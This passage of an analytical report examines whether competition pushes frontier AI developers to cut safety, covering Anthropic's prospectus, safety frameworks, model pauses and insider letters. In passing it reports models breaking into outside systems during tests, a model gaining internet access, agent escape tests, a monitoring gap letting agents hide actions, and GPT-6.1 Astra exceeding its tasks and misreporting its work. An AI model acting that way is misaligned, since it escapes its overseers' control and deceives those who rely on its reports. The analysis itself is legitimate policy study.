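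**Fixed costs add to the pressure.** Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company would have to pay these bills whether or not a new model was ready. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford a pause of a few months, but a long pause that sent customers to rivals would be much harder to survive.

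Two other risk factors concern harm beyond the developer that causes it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and heavy regulation on the whole industry. This is a commercial version of the shared hazard, and it gives each developer some reason to want its rivals to be careful. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, nobody could compensate some of the people harmed, as the argument's fourth premise requires.

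Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion from the filing. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI, and that it would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. This fits *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the evaluators but left limits on the speed of progress to agreement among companies and governments. It fits less well with Anthropic's announcement at the end of November of a six-week delay and a 14-day rule, which it made without waiting for anyone else. Both steps are small compared with the slowdown Amodei wants for the industry.

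### A filing compared with an essay

Investors who lose money can sue a company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something important. An essay on a chief executive's website carries much less legal risk. The claim that Anthropic delayed a training run is therefore more credible in the prospectus than it would be in an essay alone, as even Tech Trenches accepts. But the SEC doesn't vouch for a prospectus. According to the cover page of Anthropic's prospectus, no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy, and the SEC's decision on 18 November to let the sale go ahead (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't change that.

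The law also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because investors can't easily complain about a risk they were warned of. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A sentence saying that safety measures "could" slow Anthropic down shows that the company and its lawyers thought this possible and worth mentioning, but not how likely it is or how much speed Anthropic has lost.

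The prospectus presents the delayed training run as a possible cost to investors, while Amodei's November essay, published after the shares were on sale, presents what Tech Trenches takes to be the same delay as an act of responsibility. These descriptions are compatible, since a responsible developer would sometimes have to accept a costly delay. The prospectus is more useful as evidence about competition because the company had no obvious public-relations reason to tell investors that safety might hurt their returns.

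The filing also describes who could force Anthropic to change course. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of other people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force faster releases with their votes alone, though this structure doesn't stop customers from leaving for a better model. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

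### How safety policies spread

Frontier safety policies are the best test so far of whether competition leads AI developers into a "race to the top" on safety, because nearly every leading developer now has one and their dates are public.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three share a basic design in which the developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests for them and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Meta published its framework and xAI a draft of its own in February 2025, by which time the voluntary practice had become normal among leading developers.

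Governments, however, were also pressing developers to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, which explains why Meta and xAI published when they did. California later legally required such policies from large developers. The early adoption by OpenAI and Google DeepMind is therefore better evidence for the race to the top than the later adoption by Meta and xAI, though it too coincided with government pressure.

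Amodei describes three ways a careful company can influence its rivals. Rivals can adopt its published safety methods, they can match its practices to compete for staff, and its detailed risk reports can help the public oversee the whole industry. He thinks the pressure to match practices comes mainly from recruits, and sometimes from customers and the media. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, so he is claiming that this happens alongside a race to the top.

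The evidence about recruits is Amodei's own account of what happens after they tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices partly to show that they would fit in. If they gave a rival the same reason, it would overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. The effect could still be good, but it would depend on a mistake the rival might eventually notice.

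**A developer can match a rival's safety policy on paper without doing as much safety work.** Recruits and customers can see whether a company has a policy, but few can tell how much testing it pays for, so competition for them rewards the policy more than the testing. OpenAI, for example, gave its embedded evaluators less access than it had promised. Mowshowitz similarly objects to risk reports because he thinks any developer could game them if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, so even a company that takes the exercise seriously may treat the legal version as a separate task.

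Exceptions in company policies can spread, as promises can, because a developer that looks to its rivals for acceptable standards will also find their exceptions. Anthropic's 2024 exception for cases where rivals are careless came before similar clauses at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This order doesn't prove that either company copied Anthropic, since each could have reached the idea independently.

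Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave dangers that Anthropic's own precautions can't remove. In the more hopeful earlier draft, it wrote of safe and trustworthy AI that "the market will reward it". The warning doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that good practices usually spread, because a risk factor describes what could go wrong. But the company considers the failure of this race to the top a serious enough possibility to disclose.

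### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits the companies to internal controls on safety, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

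The accord goes beyond the race to the top in one respect, because all the leading American developers accepted the same commitments at once and none had to go first. An auditor could also check things that recruits and customers can't see, such as whether a developer did the tests its policy requires. Audits will help less if developers can replace a strict auditor, as Chilean drivers could avoid a strict inspector.

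The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a developer could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Amodei wants companies to agree on such limits too, but he says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, even when the companies say the purpose is safety.

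## Decisions to release or hold back a model

A clause about rivals in a company's policy shows that the company expected pressure from them. Its response to that pressure is easier to see when the company has a powerful model ready and must decide whether to release it. Developers have made several such decisions in public since 2022, some hasty and some cautious.

Researchers who study single decisions often use process tracing, which means putting the events in order and looking for the evidence that each possible cause would have left. If a company fixed its launch date before the safety tests began, for example, good test results can't be the reason it chose that date. This can rule out explanations, but a few cases can't show how often competitive pressure outweighs caution, partly because outsiders don't hear about most decisions. Companies publicise their own restraint and unhappy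 employees leak stories of haste, but uneventful launches leave little evidence to study.

### Early chatbots and GPT-4o

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the first version of Claude. Amodei decided not to release it, partly because he wanted to avoid setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In the magazine's view, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected he had made the right choice but admitted that it was "not totally clear-cut".

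Google had also been cautious, showing its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 without opening it to the general public. After ChatGPT became popular, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft unveiled one for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Both companies knew that such models make up facts. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some early users and declared its love for a New York Times columnist. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each.

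Competition is the best explanation for these launches. Google's technology had improved since 2021 but still produced false information, and the main change was that Google now had a successful rival. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft could fairly argue that only real users would have found some of Bing's problems. The launches mostly damaged the companies' own reputations.

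The launch of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet that date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. Outside experts it recruited had worked with earlier versions for about two and a half months, so OpenAI rushed only part of the testing.

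If the Post's account is right, the launch date determined how long those tests lasted. But OpenAI may have chosen that date for reasons other than Google's conference.

Anthropic faced similar pressure in February 2025, when safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch, and after almost a week of tests the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Amodei described the decision as painful because of market pressure. The episode is evidence of restraint, but also of strong competitive pressure, since even such a short delay was painful.

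Three months later, Anthropic's testers found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices make such weapons. The company released it with stricter safeguards. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level of danger, with detailed warning signs, before reaching the current one. The company had published only general thresholds. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. By that account, Anthropic followed the policy then in force, but only because it had changed the earlier requirement.

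### Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic held back a much more valuable model, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it called it too dangerous for the public and gave access only to selected organisations. Amodei later put the whole delay at four months, from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. He thought this delay had used up much of a several-month lead.

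Outsiders can confirm part of Anthropic's account of Mythos. Organisations with access could see what the model could do, and others could see that it wasn't for sale to them. But the size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate, and safety may not have been the only motive for limiting access. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of chips might have limited access anyway. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

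OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month without waiting for Anthropic, although it would have had less reason to hold its model back if that model was less dangerous than Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Most of the chips freed from Astra-class models meanwhile went to other models, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

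A second pause began around 20 September, when a research model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run within hours. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better protection, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns and used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. They found flaws that the company hadn't known about, some of which let agents reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

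The pause produced some safety work that OpenAI can point to, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. It resumed training three weeks before it announced this on 23 October, so a rival that wanted to match the pause couldn't have known during that time that it was over. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

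OpenAI later said, without giving a figure, that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The eleven-day pause was short compared with the roughly seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, but a pause in training can delay more than one later product.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects and that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1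 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. This is an example, within a single AI model, of the conflict between safety and performance that mathematical models of the race assume.

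Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve it. A company that pays for an AI agent soon notices if the agent exceeds its instructions or misreports its work. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and another one involving a new product would have been very damaging. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch to avoid a fault that customers would notice, but weaker evidence that it would do so to avoid dangers they would never see.

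OpenAI launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been. In the meantime, it could sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, but rivals overtook its top model on some measures. Before the new launch, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's overall index at a lower introductory price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on a revised version of the index, ahead of Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65.

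In some respects, the successor was no safer. OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI expanded monitoring and tightened its filters. It opened the model to paying subscribers and developers on the same day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

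GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that the reports didn't name. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem in seven weeks or accepted worse safety results because its rivals had moved ahead.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he cited the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. By late October, Meta had released a model called Muse Wonder, which trailed the leader by nine points on Artificial Analysis's index. Meta may have lost little by waiting because it wasn't competing for first place, but a trailing company can also feel more pressure to hurry.

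### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

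Anthropic's CEO called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Measured by releases, Google was roughly six to ten weeks behind the leaders in late October, so a six-week delay could be enough for a rival to catch up.

Modeling by the AI Futures Project suggests that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research while the training run waits, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November. The estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions,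 and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

On the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new system for capabilities research slows the technology more than the measure that got the most press coverage, which seems to slow it least. If the company kept to the wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

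The postponement has other possible explanations. Anthropic benefits from protection against theft whether or not it makes the public safer, and large training runs can be delayed for technical reasons. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The October prospectus makes it likely that Anthropic postponed something, but it doesn't show that the company would otherwise have been ready in November.

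Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. If investors had expected the delay to cost the company its position, the price should have fallen. But they had several other reasons to buy:

- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. Tech Trenches, which reports this, put the rise that morning at about 7%.
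- Investors who had read the prospectus may already have known about the delay.
- Amodei's essay also asked for laws that a rich company could comply with more easily than a small rival, so some investors may have welcomed the essay for reasons unrelated to safety.

One day's trading therefore can't show that the market rewards restraint, and AI stocks had fallen after similar calls in September.

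### Did Google take advantage?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused its training and shelved a model just as Google was about to launch a new generation. The timing offers an unusual chance to see what rivals do when a developer holds back.

| Date | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training pause begins |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 23 September | Google | Says Gemini 4 is close to release |
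| 25 September | OpenAI | Discloses the incident behind the pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Google | Announces Gemini 4 Argon for selected partners |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| About 14 October | Google | Makes Argon widely available |
| 28 October | Google | Announces Gemini 4 Carbon for selected partners |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
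| 10 November | Google | Makes Carbon available to paying users |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google | Introduces Gemini 4 Neon |

Google had a motive to speed up. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and then abandoned it, and some employees doubted that Gemini 4 could match its rivals at coding, according to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. Training such a model can cost as much as $400 million. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported that months of delay had left Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic by the time it announced Argon.

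The announcement of Argon, two days after OpenAI shelved its model, was probably not an attempt to exploit the pause. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had said on 23 September that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. OpenAI hadn't yet disclosed its pause. Anthropic can't have timed Claude Opus 5.5 to exploit the pause either, because outsiders didn't know about it.

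Carbon is a less clear case. Google announced it in Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a month after OpenAI's decision and two weeks after Argon became widely available. Google could have changed its plans in that time. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that Carbon "illustrates the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward" and that Google was strengthening its safeguards at the same time. Amodei had asked the industry to slow down about six weeks earlier, and Google evidently felt no need to present itself as slowing down.

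The public part of Google's schedule shows no sign that it hurried Carbon out to exploit OpenAI's absence. A rushed release might have had a shorter period of restricted access, but Carbon's lasted 13 days, going by the date of Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, compared with about two weeks for Argon. After those 13 days, Carbon still went only to subscribers on Google's most expensive plan and to paying developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Google may still have shortened its internal testing.

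Google announced Gemini 4 Neon a day after GPT-6.2 Astra (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Google can't have built the model in a day, so at most it adjusted the date of the announcement.

Google seems to have carried on as before. It didn't match OpenAI's pause, and there is no good evidence that the pause led it to speed up. Even so, this is enough to discourage restraint, since a developer that pauses loses ground even to a rival that ignores the pause. OpenAI made roughly this complaint in November, when it said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

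As a precaution, Google gave security specialists early access to both Argon and Carbon so they could prepare their defences, and it took part in the Trump administration's voluntary process for examining models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) compares this approach with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Google may have followed Anthropic's example, but the government's process could also explain its behaviour. Google also gave up much less than Anthropic, because it limited access for two weeks rather than four months.

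It is too early to know how rivals will respond to Anthropic's postponed training run. On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing certain capability thresholds. Tech Trenches points out that the statement set no numerical threshold or timetable. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which gives some reason to want more than statements.

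### Weighing the cautious decisions

Security incidents made developers more likely to hold back models in 2026, though developers sometimes held back without one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, made between July and September, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. All the training pauses came after the first of these disclosures. But Anthropic began holding back Mythos in February, before any of them, and it had also delayed models in 2022 and 2025. Google launched Gemini 4 even after its own incident.

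The objection that developers gave up little by holding back models is stronger. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 three weeks before it announced its postponement, and OpenAI kept selling other models while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A precaution that sacrifices little can still be a good one, but it is a weak test of the crowding-out argument, which concerns precautions that make a developer lose its position. Mythos is the best counterexample, if Anthropic's estimate of its lost lead is right.

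Outsiders can check whether a company has held back a product more easily than whether it has delayed training, because training schedules are private. Even when they can see a delay, they can't tell from it why the company waited. Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro without citing safety, and a company with a disappointing model could be tempted to call its delay a precaution. Evaluators working inside a company could confirm when a training run was supposed to start and whether the models were ready. OpenAI has also promised to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time. If it does, outsiders will have some way to judge whether a pause slowed the company's progress.

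These decisions suggest that competition does not fully determine what developers do. Developers gave up launches and training time that they could have used, and at least once they gave up a large part of a lead. But they seem to wait longer when their lead is larger. Anthropic waited four months with Mythos, when it believed it was several months ahead. With rivals close behind, it waited about a week in 2025 and plans to wait at least six weeks now, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. In Armstrong's model, too, a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A handful of cases can't establish the pattern, particularly when the companies estimate their own leads.

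Anthropic's next decision could be more informative. If its security and alignment work isn't finished in January and a rival has pulled ahead, the company will have to either extend the delay, as Amodei promised, or start the training run anyway.

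## What staff, executives and experts report

Outsiders may learn how long a company delayed a model, but only insiders know how much rivals influenced the decision. Since 2024, many insiders have described the pressure they work under in resignation statements, essays and an open letter. Their accounts deserve most weight when they could see what they describe and had something to lose by describing it. Blaming rivals is also convenient, because it lets a researcher keep a well-paid job, or a company keep building, without defending the choice.

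### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, among the signers.

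The signers wrote that AI may soon automate AI research and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow all frontier developers together, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter directly supports the argument's fifth premise, that no developer can bind the rest. It doesn't show that safety effort has fallen, because the signers mention no skipped tests or reduced budgets. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, went beyond what the signers wrote when he read the letter as an admission that competition pushes companies to release products before they know how to control them.

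Mowshowitz quotes some signers' own comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever "is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find.

Readers can infer little about a person's wider beliefs from a signature. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately chose wording that people could accept even if they doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, complained that this wording played down the danger of human extinction.

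The signers also selected themselves. On the evening the letter launched, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The rest may have disagreed, kept quiet or not yet seen the letter. Anthropic's share may be higher only because it attracts people who worry about AI.

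Signing the letter was probably not very risky at Anthropic or OpenAI, since both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company has reason to like a letter that blames industry-wide pressure rather than the company's own choices. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have expected trouble or just wanted privacy.

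An anonymous survey of a random sample of each company's staff would better show how common these views are. Researchers would have to ask about events as well as opinions, such as whether a rival's launch had shortened any safety test the person worked on in the past year. Asking experts how likely a catastrophe is doesn't measure this, because someone can give a high number without thinking that competition is the cause.

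### People who resigned

When Jan Leike, the former head of Superalignment, left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained about "shiny products" and blamed the company's priorities rather than its rivals, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). His account is good evidence that safety lost out inside OpenAI, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason. He later joined Anthropic, a competitor, which could suggest bias, but anonymous sources who described the team's shortage of chips support his account.

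Altman and Brockman replied that there was no proven method for reaching AGI and that practical experience could help them find one, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. OpenAI had long argued that people would find an AI system's flaws sooner if many of them could use it early, which would make releasing products part of safety work. This is a reasonable answer for flaws that ordinary users notice, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

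Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

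Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He objected to the companies taking part in such a dangerous race at all, with safety work that he considered inadequate. Some of the coverage suggested more than this. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, summarised his message as saying that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

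He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. If he is right, a developer may hurry because its staff imagine that a rival is hurrying, even when the rival is being careful. This fits Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's early warning that talk of a race can help start one.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, which limits what he could have seen of its decisions. He left two months before he would have received his first shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), researchers who had resigned over safety before him had generally worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes it easier to believe that Coxon was sincere, but it isn't evidence that his predictions are accurate.

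Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that people there believed AI could kill everyone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an unusual admission from someone still in such a job. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the claim that Anthropic was irresponsible.

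Many people justify working at a frontier developer by arguing that someone worse would otherwise build the technology. William Saunders, who left OpenAI, compares them to the Manhattan Project scientists, who also had plausible reasons to build a terrible weapon before somebody else did. He recommends choosing principles that would still limit the damage if those reasons turned out to be wrong. Testimony can show that people inside the companies believe they have to race, but not whether they are right.

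### What the companies' leaders say they can't do alone

Amodei asked for more as 2026 went on. In June, he wanted the government to require tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some of its advantage. In November, he asked for legislation because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public.

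In September, Altman was more confident about what companies could do without the government. He wrote that they didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he added, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had begun writing safety cases (arguments that a training run is safe enough) before major reinforcement learning runs. Altman thought companies mainly needed the government's help with international coordination.

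Within days, OpenAI began the September pause that it later described as costly. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman said in a statement that shared standards were essential so that more careful developers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The two positions are compatible, because a company can start taking precautions alone but need its rivals to join before it can go much further. The November statement puts more emphasis on the disadvantages of acting alone, some of which OpenAI had experienced by then.

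The two companies' proposals differ most on enforcement. The table compares the OpenAI statement with Amodei's plan, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on self-improvement | A much more capable new model could not help develop later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work | No waiting period |
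| Limit on capability | No training or release beyond set thresholds without matching progress in safety | No progress beyond set thresholds without adequate safeguards |
| How to set the thresholds | A qualified agency decides | Developers use perplexity and other tests, starting with how well people can monitor the models |
| Enforcement | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | No law or enforcer named |

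Executives know best how a delay would hurt their companies, but they also have reasons to describe danger as an industry-wide problem. Pachocki proposed common limits in November, a week after California sued OpenAI for allegedly developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to stress that every developer faced the same pressures. But Pachocki had already signed the July letter, so the lawsuit can't explain why he first supported coordination.

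Some critics dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, one of several readings described in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This reading fits poorly with the fall in AI stocks after the leaders called for a slowdown. It also can't explain the November essay, which came out 11 days after the listing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Amodei still had a share price to think about, and a reputation for caution may help Anthropic attract staff and customers.

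The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* pointed out that both companies kept releasing their most advanced models after calling for restraint. The companies replied that they had promised to slow down, not stop. This is consistent with what they had said, but a promise to slow down is hard to test because nobody outside the companies knows how fast they would otherwise have gone.

### Objections to a slowdown and to common rules

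Mark Zuckerberg's example of the delayed Muse model suggests that companies can already hold back when they find a problem, which would make common rules unnecessary. But Meta was not in the lead when it delayed the model, and some of his senior colleagues sound more worried. Zhao signed the July letter, and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over completely unconstrained self-improvement.

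Other critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit themselves instead of the public. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear of AI to do this. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar argument about Amodei's November essay. Le Pogam warned that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

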